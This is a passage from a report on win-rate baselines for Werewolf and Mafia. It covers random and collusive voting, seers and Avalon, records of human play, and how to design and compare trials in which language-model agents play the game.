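Knight proves that when there is one wolf, Vote-Left followed by random voting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the whole game. Nobody breaks the voting pattern if everyone follows the strategy, so the proof must assume what villagers would believe if somebody did. Knight assumes they would believe that player is a wolf until the player's card shows otherwise.

The switch also affects the villagers' incentives to follow the rule. At (5, 1), a villager could break the pattern and vote for someone at random. This adds a second vote against that player, which guarantees their elimination, and wins the game with probability 1/4. If the village will switch to random votes later, following the rule gives this villager a 1/3 chance of winning and still being alive. If the village will keep using Vote-Left to the end, that chance falls to 1/5, and the villager should break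 the pattern.

Knight proves that when there are two or more wolves, no player gains by being the first to break the pattern before the endgame. Several wolves who break it together can't escape punishment either. For the endgame, Knight checked every state with two, three or four wolves by computer and found that a wolf's best response to random votes is always to join the collusion. The villagers' best endgame strategy remains unknown. The votes on one late day carry information about who the wolves are, which the villagers might be able to use the next day. Knight tried having all villagers vote for the first survivor in the agreed order, which removes a wolf whenever one is in that position. But the wolves can plan their earlier killings around the order, and in groups the size of those on television, this strategy did worse than random voting.

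These proofs assume that players want to survive. In *The Traitors*, only players who survive to the end can share the prize, so Knight counts a player as winning only if they survive and their side wins. Braverman and colleagues give players team goals, so a dead villager wins if the village does. At (5, 1) under random elimination, a villager has a 46.7% chance of winning under the team definition but only 33.3% under Knight's.

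Team goals also weaken the threat of punishment, because a wolf may accept being voted out to help the other wolves. Knight compared sacrifice with obedience in every pre-endgame state with up to 25 players and five wolves. Sacrifice never helped the villagers and helped the wolves in eight states, by at most 1.9 percentage points. So if a prompt tells agents that they win whenever their side wins, Knight's figures are still a good approximation, but the proof that nobody will deviate doesn't apply.

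### Choosing a baseline for a test

The random-elimination baseline is the right standard if the village can hold a fair draw. Software can allow this by collecting a number from each player and publishing them all at once, or by announcing a random seat each day that players may use or ignore. If the village wins less often than the baseline under these conditions, it has done worse than a method available to it.

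If the agents talk in turn and then vote simultaneously, with no lottery, a researcher should report the collusion baseline as well as the random one. In a seven-player game with two wolves, the wolves win 77.1% of games if everyone votes at random, and 89.6% if the wolves coordinate their votes against random villagers. If the wolves win 85% of a long run of games, they may have deceived the villagers or merely coordinated their votes. The voting records can help to distinguish these explanations, since colluding wolves vote for the same villager far more often than they would by chance. A win rate clearly above 89.6% is harder to explain by coordination alone and suggests that the villagers are voting for the wrong people. A rate clearly below 77.1% means that the villagers are finding wolves, or that the wolves are giving themselves away.

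When players vote openly in turn, even the collusion baseline is too low to be an upper limit on the wolves' win rate. If both wolves vote after all the villagers and can see the earlier votes, the same kind of calculation gives them a win rate of about 97% at (7, 2) against random voters. The baseline calculation should therefore include the voting order. Knight's Vote-Left figures are appropriate when the trial tells agents the rule or when they work it out themselves.

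A trial with one wolf avoids the choice between the first two baselines. A lone wolf has nobody to collude with, so both baselines give the same figure when votes are simultaneous. For seven players, that figure is 45.7%.

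## Baselines for games with a seer or other informed roles

Random elimination is the village's best method only while no villager has a reason to prefer one target to another. A seer has such a reason, so a village with a seer may be able to beat the random-elimination baseline. By how much depends on whether the seer can share what they know in a way that a wolf cannot fake.

### One seer in a very large group

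Braverman and colleagues proved that a single seer changes the break-even number of wolves from about 0.643√R, for R players, to a fixed share of the group. Their theorem covers large groups in which the share of wolves, η, is below 1/49 (about 2%). For any such share, the wolves' chance of winning stays between two limits that don't depend on group size. Both limits are strictly between 0 and 1, and the upper one approaches zero as η does.

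Suppose a group of ten billion players includes a million wolves, or one in 10,000. Without a seer, the wolves would be almost certain to win, because there are more than 15 times as many as the break-even number for that game. With one seer, the limits in the proof keep their chance of winning below 11%.

Having the seer hunt wolves doesn't work in a large group. Braverman and colleagues estimate that the seer would live long enough to find about half of them. The village would then have to face the other half, still far more than √R wolves, without a seer.

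The seer should collect the names of innocent players instead. For the first √η × R rounds, the seer checks players at random and tells nobody, while the village votes by lottery. The seer then lists the living villagers they have cleared, privately sends each of them the encrypted list, and asks the whole group to vote the seer out. When the seer dies, their card is revealed, which proves that the list is genuine.

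From then on, the listed villagers know one another, just as the wolves do. Each day, before the real vote, the players hold a secret ballot. The highest-ranked survivor on the list picks a random player who isn't on it and privately tells the other members, who all vote for that player. The remaining villagers abstain, so the members win the ballot as long as they outnumber the wolves. The village then votes openly for whoever the ballot chose. Because the messages and the ballot are secret, the wolves don't learn which villagers to kill.

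With 100 wolves among 10,000 players, the seer would spend 1,000 rounds checking. A rough calculation from the proof gives the seer about an 80% chance of surviving that long and finishing with about 790 living villagers on the list, against about 90 wolves. The village then loses at most about 23% of the time, so it wins at least roughly 60% of all games. Without a seer, 64 wolves would be enough to give each side an even chance of winning.

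The strategy also discourages false claims. If several players claim to be the seer, the village votes them all out in the order they spoke, so a wolf who lies is sure to be voted out.

The theorem shows how the break-even number grows, but its limits on the wolves' chance of winning are far too loose to serve as a baseline. When wolves make up just under 1/49 of the players, the proof guarantees only that they win more than about one game in 70 million and fewer than 119 in 120. The lower limit is based on the chance that wolves who kill at random hit the seer early.

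### What a real table lacks

Most real games don't allow private messages between villagers or a secret ballot. Some groups also keep dead players' roles hidden, so the seer's death doesn't confirm that they were the seer. Wang objects that the private messages and revealed roles depart from how people actually play.

For groups that can't keep secrets, Braverman and colleagues offer a weaker strategy. The seer waits until they have cleared more than half of the living players, then publishes the list and is voted out to prove it. The cleared villagers are now a majority and can openly vote out everyone else. Few seers live long enough to do this. The proof guarantees only a 1-in-108 chance of success, and only if fewer than one player in 72 is a wolf. A wolf team on the order of √R also has a real chance of killing the seer before the list is published.

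Voting out the seer is also more dangerous in a small village. At (7, 2), the village can survive only one wrong elimination under the parity rule, and voting out the seer uses it up. At (5, 2), voting out the seer loses the game immediately.

### Calculations under more ordinary rules

Bi and Tanaka (2015), in *対話のない人狼ゲームの戦略* ("Strategies for Werewolf without dialogue"), tried to calculate the best play for both sides when dead players' roles stay hidden. Their village has a seer and a guard (called the doctor in other versions), who protects one player each night. To make the problem manageable, they required the seer to announce their role on the first day, the guard never to reveal theirs, and the wolves to pose as plain villagers throughout.

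Bi and Tanaka used CFR+, a form of counterfactual regret minimisation that other researchers had already used to solve a version of poker. The program plays both sides many times. At each decision, it keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done than the strategy it was using, and it shifts towards the alternatives with the highest totals. When one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all these strategies approaches an equilibrium. Their strategies came close to equilibrium, with an exploitability (how much a best response could gain against them) below 0.003.

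The village won more than half the time with commonly used numbers of wolves. Bi and Tanaka take this as a sign that posing as plain villagers is a poor strategy for wolves, since a fair and interesting game should give each side a chance of winning near 50%. The evidence is indirect, because the calculation didn't include a wolf who claims to be the seer. The calculation also can't put a limit on the village's chance in the full game, because allowing false claims could only help the wolves, letting the seer and guard choose when to speak could only help the village, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

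Wang simplified the problem differently, with an "honesty rule" that lets only the real seer claim the role. Everyone then believes the seer, who only has to decide when to speak. A seer who waits will have more checks to report, but may die before reporting them. Wang simulated games in which the seer reveals everything on a day fixed in advance, and looked for the best day.

| Ordinary villagers, with one seer and two wolves | Best day to speak | Village wins |
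|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 35% |
| 5 | 2 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 56% |
| 12 | 4 | 62% |

The second row describes an eight-player game that opens with a night. If a sixth ordinary villager replaced the seer and the village chose whom to eliminate by lottery, it would win 22.9% of the time, so an honest and trusted seer roughly doubles its chance.

Having the seer speak on a fixed day is only a rule of thumb, because the best day also depends on what the seer has found. Wang worked backwards through the possible states of the seer's knowledge and compared speaking with waiting in each. With three villagers, one wolf and a seer, the seer should speak on the first day whatever the first check showed.

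Even under the honesty rule, the game has more than one equilibrium. In one, the villagers ignore the seer, so the seer gains nothing by speaking, and the villagers can do no better than their lottery. Wang's strategy is the best equilibrium for the village. Anyone who quotes an equilibrium win rate for a game with a seer therefore needs to say which equilibrium it comes from.

The 47% figure is probably too high for a game in which wolves can lie. Wang considers the full game nearly impossible to calculate, but shows that the villagers can't safely adopt a rule that commits them to trusting a claimant regardless of what anyone says later, because the wolves would know the rule and one of them could meet its conditions.

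### The last three players

The effect of a false claim is easiest to see when only a wolf, a villager and a seer are left. Suppose everyone knows that the seer has found the wolf, but the villager doesn't know which of the other two is the wolf. The seer and the wolf vote for each other, so the villager decides the game. The Mini-Mafia experiment puts language models in this position.

In *Analysis of Strategies in Werewolf Game by Three Players*, Osawa and Satoh (2016) studied a game in which a seer, a villager and a wolf each speak once, simultaneously, and then vote. If each player receives one vote, the game is a draw. They found that the seer shouldn't always tell the truth. Suppose the villager and the wolf both claim to be the seer, and the villager happens to accuse the wolf while the wolf accuses the real seer. If the seer stays quiet, the game is drawn, but if the seer also accuses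 the wolf, nobody can tell who is lying and the village may lose. If the village counts a draw as a loss, however, the seer does best by telling the truth, and the wolf should also claim to be the seer.

Osawa and Satoh list the possible outcomes without giving their probabilities. We calculated the probabilities below by assuming that the seer always claims the role and names the wolf, and that the villager never claims to be the seer.

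If the wolf already knows who the seer is and the two speak simultaneously, each accuses the other in the same words. The villager cannot tell which of them is the wolf, so the wolf wins half the time.

Copying the seer's claim is riskier if the wolf doesn't know who the seer is. A wolf who accuses the villager reveals itself, because the villager knows the accusation is false. With simultaneous claims, the wolf accuses the seer half the time and wins half of those games, or one in four overall.

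Speaking in turn gives the villager another clue. Suppose the six possible speaking orders are equally likely, the seer claims the role on their first turn, and the villager believes whoever claims it first, unless that person accuses the villager.

| Speaking order | What happens | Wolf's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Seer, villager, wolf | The seer claims first | 0 |
| Seer, wolf, villager | The seer claims first | 0 |
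| Villager, seer, wolf | The seer claims first | 0 |
| Villager, wolf, seer | The villager makes no claim, so the wolf knows that the third player is the seer and accuses them first | 1 |
| Wolf, seer, villager | The wolf claims first but has to guess whom to accuse | 1/2 |
| Wolf, villager, seer | The wolf claims first but has to guess whom to accuse | 1/2 |

The wolf's average chance of winning is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/6 = 1/3. The wolf can't improve on this by keeping quiet, because the seer would then claim first. The village therefore wins at least two thirds of the time, compared with one third if it votes at random.

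The result assumes that the wolf doesn't know who the seer is. If the wolf has learned this earlier in the game, it always wins when it speaks before the seer, and its average chance of winning rises to 1/2. The rule would also be dangerous on the first day of a longer game, because a wolf could claim before the seer had found anything, and the villagers would have to believe it.

Wolves would soon exploit a rule like this if players could learn from one game to the next. Osawa, Wang and Satoh (2017), in *進化シミュレーションを用いた３人人狼の分析* ("An analysis of three-player Werewolf by evolutionary simulation"), found that lying became dominant for a time but no strategy remained stable. Tamai (2020), in *3者間人狼における他者の投票行動を考慮した戦略の検討* ("Three-player Werewolf strategies that take others' votes into account"), had players repeatedly predict each other's votes and revise their own, and the same strategies recurred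 at regular intervals. Rock-paper-scissors also cycles when each player keeps switching to the move that would have beaten the other's last one, yet it has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. The cycles therefore don't mean that three-player Werewolf has no equilibrium.

### Exact values for The Resistance and Avalon

Researchers have exact values for two close relatives of Werewolf, The Resistance and Avalon. In The Resistance, nobody dies. Players take turns proposing a team for a mission, and everyone votes on each proposal. Any member of the informed minority who gets onto the team can make the mission fail, and the majority needs three successful missions out of five. Avalon adds special roles. The most important is Merlin, a member of the majority who knows who is in the minority. Merlin has to use this knowledge discreetly, because the minority also wins if it identifies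 Merlin at the end.

Carminati and colleagues calculated how often the majority wins with best play, when two of the players belong to the minority.

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None (The Resistance) | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin, and one minority player hidden from Merlin | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin, and both minority players hidden from Merlin | 27.8% | 29.1% |
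| Merlin and three other special roles | 55.8% | too large to solve |

To get these figures, they first imagined a mediator whom everyone knows to be on the majority's side. The majority loses nothing if its members privately tell the mediator all they know and then follow its recommendations. Minority players can lie to the mediator, but they expose themselves if they say something an honest player could not have said. This reduces a game with many players and endless possible conversations to a contest between the mediator and a single opponent who directs the whole minority. Standard algorithms can solve that contest, partly because further simplifications cut the five-player game from about 10^56 positions to 10^8 or fewer.

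The players can then replace the mediator with secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods that let people calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. This works if the minority is less than half of the group and players can send private messages. The four values for The Resistance and for Avalon with only Merlin match those that Paul Christiano worked out by hand in 2018, which is good evidence that the method is sound.

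In the five-player game, Merlin more than doubles the majority's chance of winning. Adding a Merlin who can't see either opponent reduces the chance only from 30% to 27.8%. If this Merlin were useless, the chance would fall to 20%, because the minority can still guess Merlin's identity one time in three. Carminati and colleagues explain that merely having one distinguishable card helps the majority coordinate. Adding a powerless role to Werewolf may therefore change the baseline too.

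The method requires private messages, so it doesn't carry over to Werewolf as people usually play it. Private messages can greatly change a game's value. In the coin-matching game with ten players choosing simultaneously, they raise the good side's chance of winning from one in 512 to one in 11. Carminati and colleagues prove that finding the best result with public talk alone is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. They leave open whether any method is guaranteed to finish.

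### The usual eight-player test game

Many trials with language models use the same line-up as the Kaggle game: two wolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) takes this line-up from an earlier test platform, Werewolf Arena. Nobody seems to have published an exact value for this game.

Researchers who apply counterfactual regret minimisation to Werewolf have had to shrink the game first. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game with Iterative Latent* (2025) describes a version with only 13 basic actions, such as accusing a particular player or claiming to be the seer. The game tree was still too big to search in full, so the program estimated regrets with a neural network. *Applying Monte Carlo CFR to the 5-player Werewolf game* (Kojima, Uchitane and colleagues, 2021) used established tactics to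 reduce a five-player game. Its agent won more often against programs from a competition after learning, but a win rate against those particular opponents doesn't give the value of the game.

The random-elimination baseline for the eight-player game is easy to calculate by extending the recurrence to track whether the doctor is alive. The village has a 22.1% chance of winning if the game opens with a night, the parity rule applies, the wolves attack a random non-wolf every night, and the doctor protects a random living player, possibly themselves. This figure, which is also this report's own calculation, is slightly lower than the 22.9% for a game without a doctor, because saving one player leaves an even number at the next vote, which hurts a village that votes at random.

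A village that can hold a fair lottery can guarantee itself this 22.1% chance of winning, so its chance with best play is at least that high. If the software lets the wolves attack nobody, they can lower this minimum to 20.0% by sparing everyone on the first night.

A researcher can look for a higher floor by writing down a village strategy that uses the special roles and covers every pattern of claims. For example, the seer might come forward on the second day, the doctor might then protect the seer every night, and the village might vote out both claimants if two players claim to be the seer. The researcher then holds this strategy fixed and searches for the wolves' best response, including when to counterclaim and whom to kill. The village's win rate against that response is a floor, but testing only a few plausible wolf strategies wouldn't establish one, because a cleverer wolf might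 do better.

Simulation is accurate enough for the final step, since 100,000 games for each pair of strategies give a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. Finding the best response is the hard part, but it is much easier than solving the whole game because only one side still has decisions to make.

Fixing the wolves' strategy and finding the village's best response usually gives a ceiling too high to be useful, because the villagers could expose the wolves with a password. A better method is to give the village help that it doesn't have in the real game, such as a moderator who publicly confirms the seer's identity and findings on request. The village can ignore the help, so its best possible result can't be worse than it would be without it. The researcher needs the village's best strategy in this easier game, because the result of a merely good one might fall below the real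 game's true value.

Wang's 47% is a rough guide to where such a ceiling might lie, although that game has no doctor and its seer speaks on a fixed day. A village of language models that wins 35% of its games does better than random voting, but nobody yet knows how close it comes to the best possible play.

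## How often human players win

Five records of human play include both a count of games and enough of the rules to calculate the win rate under random elimination. Knight counted seasons of *The Traitors* from the show's fan wiki. Challis had people play without talking for *Applicability and Implementation of Optimal Strategies in Partial Information Environments*, the 2023 thesis that describes the all-in vote. Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib about six games he played at a convention. Toomai, a member of the forum MafiaScum, kept statistics on 473 introductory games in *The Newbie Matrix6 stats thread (complete)*. *Analysis of Voting Behavior in One Night Werewolf* (Nishizaki, Sakaguchi and Ozaki, 2017) covers 100 games of a ten-minute version with a single vote, played by ten students.

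| Games | Village won | 95% interval | Random elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Traitors* | 35 of 89 (39%) | 29–50% | 14–38%, depending on the start |
| Challis, no talking | 37 of 80 (46%) | 35–58% | 48% |
| Caplan, convention games | 6 of 6 | 54–100% | 31% |
| MafiaScum, introductory games | 217 of 473 (46%) | 41–50% | 30% |
| One Night Werewolf | 56 of 100 | 46–66% | 33% |

The interval is the range of true win rates that are plausible given the count. Villages that could talk won more often than calculated, but not necessarily because players spotted liars. Nearly all of these villages also had special roles, and *The Traitors* changes the game in other ways.

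### What the smaller records can rule out

Challis's result is the easiest to interpret because the players couldn't talk, so they couldn't accuse anyone or claim a role. The mafia won 53.8% of the 80 games, against a predicted 51.8%. In the one session with nine players, it won six games out of ten, when about seven were predicted. Without that session, it won 37 of 70, or 52.9%, against a predicted 49.2%. With only 80 games, the mafia's true win rate could be between 42% and 65%, so the experiment rules out a large human effect on silent voting but could easily have missed an effect of five percentage points.

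The village's chance of winning Caplan's games under random elimination was 30.5%, not the 39.5% he gave, which is the figure in *Werewolf Statistics* for 15 players including the moderator. His games had 15 players plus a moderator and opened with a night, so 14 players were alive at the first vote. The correction lowers the chance of six straight village wins from about 1 in 260 to about 1 in 1,240.

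But Caplan's villages had a seer. In Wang's simulations with the same fifteen roles, a village that believed an honest seer won 62% of the time. At that rate, it would win six games in a row about once in 18 attempts. The comparison is rough because real wolves can lie about being the seer, but six games are too few to show whether the villagers won by reading faces or by listening to their seer. Caplan's estimate that villages win about 90% of the time is only an impression. He might also have been less likely to write about the game if his villages had won three and lost three.

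*The Traitors* provides more games, but they are less suitable for comparison. Knight found 92 completed seasons in 30 countries. The wolves won 54, the village won 35, two had winners from both sides, and one had no winner. The wolves won 61% of the seasons that one side won outright, with an interval from 50% to 71%. A season typically starts with 20 to 25 players, three or four of them wolves. For the starting numbers that Knight lists, the wolves would win between 62.5% and 86.4% of games under random elimination, and between 90.6% and 99.9% under the collusion baseline.

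The count clearly rules out the collusion baseline. It also rules out random elimination for every start on the list except (25, 3), where the calculated wolf win rate is 62.5%. Removing one villager raises that rate to 73.1%, so measuring how far the wolves fall short of the calculation requires sorting the seasons by their starting numbers.

Even then, the show's rules would complicate the comparison. The wolves can recruit a villager to replace a wolf the village has removed, which also hides how many wolves are left. This ought to help the wolves, so it makes their low win rate harder to explain. The end game could help either side, since the players may get a last vote in positions where the wolves would already have won under the parity rule.

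Because only survivors share the prize, a villager who is good at finding wolves has a personal reason to keep quiet and avoid being murdered. A wolf may be happy to see another wolf go, because fewer people would then share the money. The village could therefore remove some wolves without having detected them.

People playing for their team sometimes offer to be voted out, which on television would mean giving up the prize. *Research into a Werewolf Game AI* (Ito and Grimbergen, 2017) found such offers in 29 of 50 games between humans. The player was usually an ordinary villager on the first day, trying to stop the village from eliminating its seer or another special role by mistake. In 22 of the 29 games the player said only that being voted out would do no harm, and in seven the player asked for it. When Ito and Grimbergen added this tactic to a program that had won a Werewolf competition,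 the village's win rate rose from 79.1% to 84.1%, over 1,000 games with each version.

### Votes before and after the first wolf is found

The forum games have nine players, two of them wolves, and start with a day phase. Under the parity rule, the village would win 29.8% of games with random elimination. Each game uses one of six combinations of special roles, such as a seer alone, or a seer and a doctor against a wolf who can block their powers. Players write posts instead of speaking, and a game lasts 39 days on average.

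Toomai also recorded which player each vote removed, which is more useful than the win rate. The table gives the results for odd numbers of players. Its last column, the detection lift, is how many times more often than chance the vote removed a wolf.

| State | Days recorded | Wolf voted out | By chance | Detection lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 2) | 474 | 19.8% | 22.2% | 0.9 |
| (7, 2) | 308 | 33.1% | 28.6% | 1.2 |
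| (5, 2) | 194 | 38.7% | 40.0% | 1.0 |
| (7, 1) | 76 | 40.8% | 14.3% | 2.9 |
| (5, 1) | 123 | 41.5% | 20.0% | 2.1 |
| (3, 1) | 132 | 44.7% | 33.3% | 1.3 |

While both wolves were alive, the village did about as well as random voting. It voted out a wolf on 326 of 1,137 days, including days with an even number of players, compared with 318 expected by chance. With one wolf left, it voted out the wolf on 211 of 506 days, compared with 114 expected by chance. The wolves won without losing anyone in 146 games (31%). With random voting, this would happen in a third of games that start with nine players, two of them wolves.

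With the observed rates for odd numbers of players, the recurrence gives the village a 43% chance of winning, close to the 46% it achieved. Resetting the rates for days with one remaining wolf to chance lowers the result to 30%. Nearly all of the village's advantage over random elimination therefore comes after the first wolf dies.

This fits the idea that voting records help expose wolves. Once the village knows that a dead player was a wolf, it can review whom that player defended, attacked and voted with. One of Caplan's readers also noticed that in larger games, finding one wolf often led to the rest because wolves were reluctant to turn on each other. The forum keeps every post and vote, but this record seems to have been of little use until a dead player's role was revealed.

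The lift of about 1.9 with one wolf left may overstate what voting records contribute. A group that has caught one wolf may be better than average, or its wolves may be clumsier. A seer who has found one wolf may also go on to find the other. The seer probably isn't the main reason, because by the time a game reached (7, 2), a seer had usually had a night to check somebody, and the vote was still only slightly better than chance. But Toomai's figures don't separate the votes by special role, so they can't confirm this.

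Forum villages also skipped the vote on 32% of days that opened at (6, 2). Under random elimination, skipping raises the village's chance of winning from 8.3% to 13.3%, because the next day opens at (5, 2). Test software that forces a vote every day removes this option.

One flaw in the record is that people drop out of month-long games, which needn't happen in trials with software agents. On average, 2.9 of the nine seats changed hands. The village won 193 of the 389 games in which up to four seats changed hands, but only 24 of the 84 in which more did. Dropouts may weaken the village, but longer games also lose more players, and people may be quicker to abandon a game that is going badly.

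### How much special roles explain

One Night Werewolf shows more clearly what informed players add. Five players draw from six cards: two ordinary villagers, two wolves, a seer, and a thief who may secretly swap cards with another player. After one discussion, the players vote once to eliminate someone, and the village wins if that player is a wolf. Village players cast more than 70% of their votes for wolves. Nishizaki and colleagues calculate that the figure would have been between 41% and 50% if players had used only their own information and otherwise guessed.

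The village's success depended on which cards were in play. With both a seer and a thief, it won 42 of 66 games (64%), compared with 29% expected from random elimination. With only one of them, it won 14 of 34 (41%), compared with 40% expected from random elimination. Thirty-four games is a small sample, with an interval from 25% to 59%, but the pattern makes sense because a thief who has taken the seer's card can say so, which makes the seer's report more believable. When the thief spoke first and the seer second, the village won 83% of the time.

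Accurate votes didn't always win games. When there was a seer but no thief, ordinary villagers named a wolf 73% of the time, but the village won six of 13 games. Those games had two wolves, so the village could split its votes between them, and the wolves held two of the five votes.

Organisers choose special roles to make the game fair, so a village win rate near 50% may reflect their adjustments more than the players' skill. According to *Balance and fun games (why town should be favoured)* (mykonian, 2016), wolves had won more than 55% of MafiaScum's standard games for at least eight years. Organisers had balanced new games by comparing them with old ones, so the bias towards wolves persisted.

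The best human baseline would come from games with talking and no special roles, but there is little evidence from such games. Forum member mykonian gives the village 30% at (9, 2). The recurrence gives the same figure, so mykonian may have calculated it rather than counted game results. Another member, callforjudgement, reports in *Open Setup Ideas and Discussion* that villages do well below the calculated 39.5% at (13, 2), though this may only be because few such games exist. One proposed reason is that villages rarely agree to vote at random, even when they can't do better. callforjudgement also says that villages do well above the calculation in games without night kills.

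Inaba, Toriumi and Takahashi (2012) analysed games from the Japanese site Werewolf BBS (1,571 of them, according to Nishizaki and colleagues) and found that some of its line-ups favoured one side. They estimated how much each role changed the wolves' chance of winning, then used only the estimates for wolves and ordinary villagers to predict games without special roles. For one wolf among 5 to 15 players, the predictions were very close to the theoretical formula. That would mean human talk makes little difference to who wins without special roles, but the predictions were extrapolated from games that had them.

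### Lying, familiarity and practice

Caplan thinks villages win because people are bad at hiding that they are cheating. His own "smug delight" gave him away in his first game as a wolf. This may well happen face to face, but we can't separate it from other causes in any of the five records. One reader suggested that villagers might be peeking at night, but another replied that the moderator would see them. On the forum, where players can't see each other's faces, villagers found wolves on the first day no more often than they would have by chance. Most of the wolves were newcomers, so even inexperienced liars can apparently get through the first day when the game is played in writing.

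How much wolves talk is a weak clue. *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia*, a study of text-based games, found that mafia players spoke more than others even though groups tended to eliminate talkative players. Nagayama, Abe and colleagues, in *Strategies for an Autonomous Agent Playing the "Werewolf game"*, looked at 431 Werewolf BBS games with three wolves. The wolves won 9% of the games in which they wrote little, and 74% when at least one of them wrote a lot and the seer didn't. They won about 4% of the games in which they exchanged few private messages, and 67% when at least two of them exchanged many. These counts cover the whole game, and a wolf who is voted out early stops writing, so the wolves may have written more because they were winning.

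Familiarity could help a village, because players can look for signs that someone is acting differently from usual, but it can also mislead them. One of Caplan's readers won a large game as a wolf so cleverly that the group voted him out first in the next half-dozen games. A group that votes on reputation like this removes wolves no more often than chance. Nobody seems to have compared win rates among friends and strangers under the same rules.

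Caplan felt that practice made him better at detecting wolves but not at being one, and pointed out that a player in his games is a wolf only two times in 15. The ten students each played 50 games of One Night Werewolf. The village's win rate in successive blocks of 25 games was 60%, 48%, 60% and 56%, with no trend. Ordinary villagers' votes became more accurate, rising from 64% in the first block to between 71% and 80% later, so the wolves may have improved as well.

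On the forum, newcomers playing for the village won 46.1% of the time and the most experienced group 45.8%. Earlier, after 197 games, Toomai had found that the village won 41.5% of games with four experienced players and 59.7% of games with three, a gap that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Members suggested that experienced players were more dangerous as wolves than useful as villagers. But Toomai was comparing win rates in many ways, and enough comparisons are likely to produce a gap of that size somewhere by chance.

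### Choosing a human baseline

When there are no special roles, Challis's games support using the calculated win rate for agents that vote without talking, but for agents that talk, no existing count of human wins is good enough to replace that figure. A researcher who wants a human win rate for games with talking will have to collect the data.

The best human figure for a game with a seer comes from the 78 forum games in which the seer was the only special role. The village won 33 of them (42%, with an interval from 31% to 54%). This figure applies to written games among mostly newcomers that start at (9, 2) with a day and use the parity rule, not to the usual eight-player test game. The forum games closest to that one also have a seer and a doctor, but one of their wolves can block special powers. The village won 45 of those 83 games (54%).

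Detection lift carries over to other group sizes more easily than a win rate does, because it compares each vote with chance in the same game state. The forum players' lift was about 1.0 while both wolves were alive and about 1.9 once one was dead, and a village of agents can be compared with them on both figures.

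## Setting up a trial whose results can be compared with a baseline

Software agents can play the same set-up hundreds of times, so a trial with them can supply the clean counts that human play lacks. The researcher has to settle the design before the first game, because almost every choice changes either the baseline or how a gap from it could be interpreted.

### Werewolf Arena as an example

*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) describes a program that several later trials have borrowed. It uses the usual eight-player line-up with two wolves, a seer and a doctor. The game opens with a night, and the wolves win once they match the other players in number. Each day allows eight speeches. Before each speech, every player bids from 0 (they would rather listen) to 4 (somebody has addressed them and they must answer), and the highest bidder speaks. If bids tie, players whom the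 last speaker mentioned have a better chance of speaking. The players then vote, and a player leaves only if they receive more than half of the votes.

Each agent remembers the events it was allowed to see and its own summary of each day's debate. The program draws eight names from a pool of 17 for each game. It also shuffles the list whenever an agent must choose a name, because agents in earlier research tended to pick the first or the last.

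The program records the bids, speeches, private reasoning and votes. It also records a practice vote after every speech, asking the players whom they would vote for at that point. The answers don't count and don't enter any player's memory, so they show how opinion moves without affecting the game. On average, a majority settled on one player between the second and fifth speech.

### Rules first, then the baseline

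The baseline has to come from the exact rules the software applies. Bailis and colleagues simulated 100,000 games of their line-up in which nobody shares information and everyone votes at random, except that wolves don't vote for each other, and the village won 1.2%. With the same eight players, the village wins 22.1% of games if a random player is eliminated each day. The gap comes mainly from the rule that eliminating a player takes a majority vote. When seven players vote separately at random, somebody gets four or more votes on only about 6% of days, so on most days nobody is eliminated while the wolves go on killing. The 1.2% figure is a suitable baseline for agents who can't talk, and 22.1% for a village that can agree on a random target.

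Published baselines are worth recalculating. Bailis and colleagues report that the village wins every game in a second version of the simulation, where the seer exposes every wolf they find and everyone believes the seer. The algorithm they print can't produce that result, because its wolves kill the seer on the first night in about one game in seven (1/6 × 7/8), and after that the village almost never wins.

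The program may also apply a different rule from the one in its description. Foaster describes two endings for its six-player game: in one place the wolves win at parity, and in another they must outnumber the villagers. In a game it quotes, two wolves and two villagers are still debating whom to eliminate, so that game did not end at parity. The game opens with a night, so five players normally reach the first vote, and the baseline is the same under either rule. But a player called the witch can save the wolves' first victim, which leaves six. Ignoring the other special powers, a village that eliminates players at random then wins 8.3% of games under the parity rule and 37.5% if wolves must outnumber villagers.

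Minor rules also affect how models fare. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model play all eight seats for 500 games under each of four rule sets. Changes to the rules on tied votes, speaking and voting order, and the doctor's powers lowered the village's win rate from 73.4% to 56.7%. Most of the drop came when the order and the tie rule changed together, so the test can't separate their effects.

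A first trial should probably leave out special roles, since nobody has an exact value for the usual eight-player game. A game of seven players with one or two wolves is enough. *Carrot-Parsnip* proposes an even simpler five-player game with a single hidden opponent. Later trials can add a seer or doctor as a separate condition, with everything else unchanged.

### Speaking in turn or at once

If all players write their messages at the same time, nobody gains from speaking last and the village can hold a number lottery. But players can't answer one another until the next round, which favours a wolf with a prepared story over one who is quick to reply.

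When players speak in turn, they can answer each other, but their place in the order affects their chance of winning. Costa and Vicente (2025) measured this effect in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* using Mini-Mafia, a game with a wolf, a villager and a seer who has identified the wolf. The three players talk for two rounds in random order and then vote. Over 14,000 games, speaking last raised the wolf's win rate by 6 percentage points and the seer's by 7. Shuffling the order evens this out over many games, but a short run may still favour one side.

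A fixed or random speaking order removes the free back-and-forth of human games, which, as *Hidden in Plain Text* points out, makes direct comparison with people difficult. Bidding for turns restores some of it but lets talkative models talk more. When GPT-4 played Gemini 1.5 Pro in Werewolf Arena, GPT-4's wolves spoke 3.1 times a round and Gemini's 1.8 times. Bailis and colleagues think this gave Gemini's villagers more chances to catch the wolves. A wolf that loses under bidding may therefore have lost because it lies badly or only because it spoke often, and a second set of games with equal turns would help to tell which.

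Votes should be simultaneous unless the baseline calculation covers voting in turn.

### Self-play or mixed play

In self-play, one model holds every seat, so good lying and poor lie detection have the same effect on the win rate. Suppose a model's village wins 23% of its games at (7, 2), as random elimination predicts. Its villagers may be voting at random, or they may be good at spotting lies but facing wolves who are equally good at telling them. Self-play works better for comparing rules, as in the Kaggle test, because the players stay the same while the rules change.

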